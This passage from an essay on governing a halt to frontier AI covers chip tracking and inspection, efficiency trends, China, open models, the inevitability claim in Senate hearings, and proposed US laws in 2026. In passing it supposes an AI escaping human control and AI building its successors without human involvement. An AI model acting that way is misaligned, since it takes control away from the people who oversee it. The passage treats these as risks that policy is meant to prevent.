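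Large data centres are also hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, an advanced chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory, require owners to keep chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared ones. Inspectors would count chips much as nuclear inspectors count and weigh plutonium. Some chips could still evade these controls, as they have evaded existing ones. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. The wide range reflects how little was known about the smuggling.

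Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the declared chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. The developer would tell inspectors how it trained the model, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that they produced the recorded weights. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because the main stage of training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. However, much of the training in newer models consists of producing answers and scoring them, which looks a lot like serving customers. People inside the companies would therefore be important, and Amodei thinks evaluators with the same access as employees are the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

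A limit on chips would also weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by about two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that trend continues, 100 chips will be enough in about six years. Progress might be slower if researchers lacked large computers for experiments, or faster if AI did the research. To keep efficiency gains from undermining the limit, Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI, and would put anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024 under international monitoring. Governments would need much more intrusive powers to enforce those rules than to watch a few hundred data centres.

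China matters most to any agreement. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a halt in the United States alone could erase that lead within a year. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years. He concludes that the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Under his proposal, if China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to.

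China has reasons both to accept and to refuse a halt. An AI that escaped human control would threaten the Chinese government as much as any other, and because China is behind, it may welcome a halt before its rival gets further ahead. But it may also refuse an agreement that keeps it in second place, as it has done with nuclear weapons. So far the American and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. Amodei welcomed White House plans for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises his reliance on democratic countries and calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big advance in AI.

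Open models also complicate a halt at the frontier. They may be only about a year behind, and a halt would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. But developers of open models often learn from the leaders, partly by training on the answers of the leaders' models (distillation). If the leaders stopped, these developers would soon catch up but would then have to make further advances themselves. Decker is therefore probably right that rivals would close the gap, but they might not then advance at the leaders' former speed.

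Some people worry that if AI development were halted, it might never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which would be hard to restart once investors had lost confidence. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She says that if the technology is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. If wolajacy is right that AI's progress is so fragile, advanced AI is far from inevitable.

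The journalist Garrison Lovely treats the claim that AI is inevitable as a sales pitch. Investors who believe that nobody can stop AI have a reason to buy in before it is too late, and lawmakers who believe it have less reason to try to stop it. The claim could still be true even if it benefits the people who make it, so Lovely's criticism is a reason for asking for evidence rather than assuming that AI can be stopped.

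### Inevitability in the US Senate

The claim had reached American lawmakers by 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes, three of which people from the industry often raised and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

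William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but left out the option of not building it. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who had called for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach also noticed that witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that all but the lightest regulation could hold it back.

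Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI. Blumenthal's words partly support this. He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers, which explains why he did not expect companies to pause voluntarily but is also a reason to make and enforce rules. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. So Blumenthal still supported regulation after giving up on a pause, though many of his colleagues took up neither. We also can't tell from hearings how senators would have acted if they had heard different witnesses.

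### Rules and promises by December 2026

Three years later, politicians were seriously discussing both a slowdown and a ban. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

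Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that somebody must be able to act on the problems auditors find. He is criticizing Amodei's September plan, which compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. He doubts that the industry will ever restrain itself, and notes that Amodei did not delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public despite his worries. In a November essay, Amodei partly answered this criticism by asking for a law and an agency that could stop a training run. On the same day, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes and disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal included no enforcement and no role for government.

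The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics, including Reason magazine in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), say that it covers too much. Lawmakers would have to define the dangerous traits broadly enough that companies cannot build around the law, but narrowly enough that it does not ban useful products. In November Casar said that his priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, but his waiting period would allow companies to use AI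 in research after it ended.

The bill has not become law, and Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects them to want strict rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

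States may act sooner. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with AI "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules. A state law could slow the leading American companies, several of which are based in California, but it could not bind their competitors in China.
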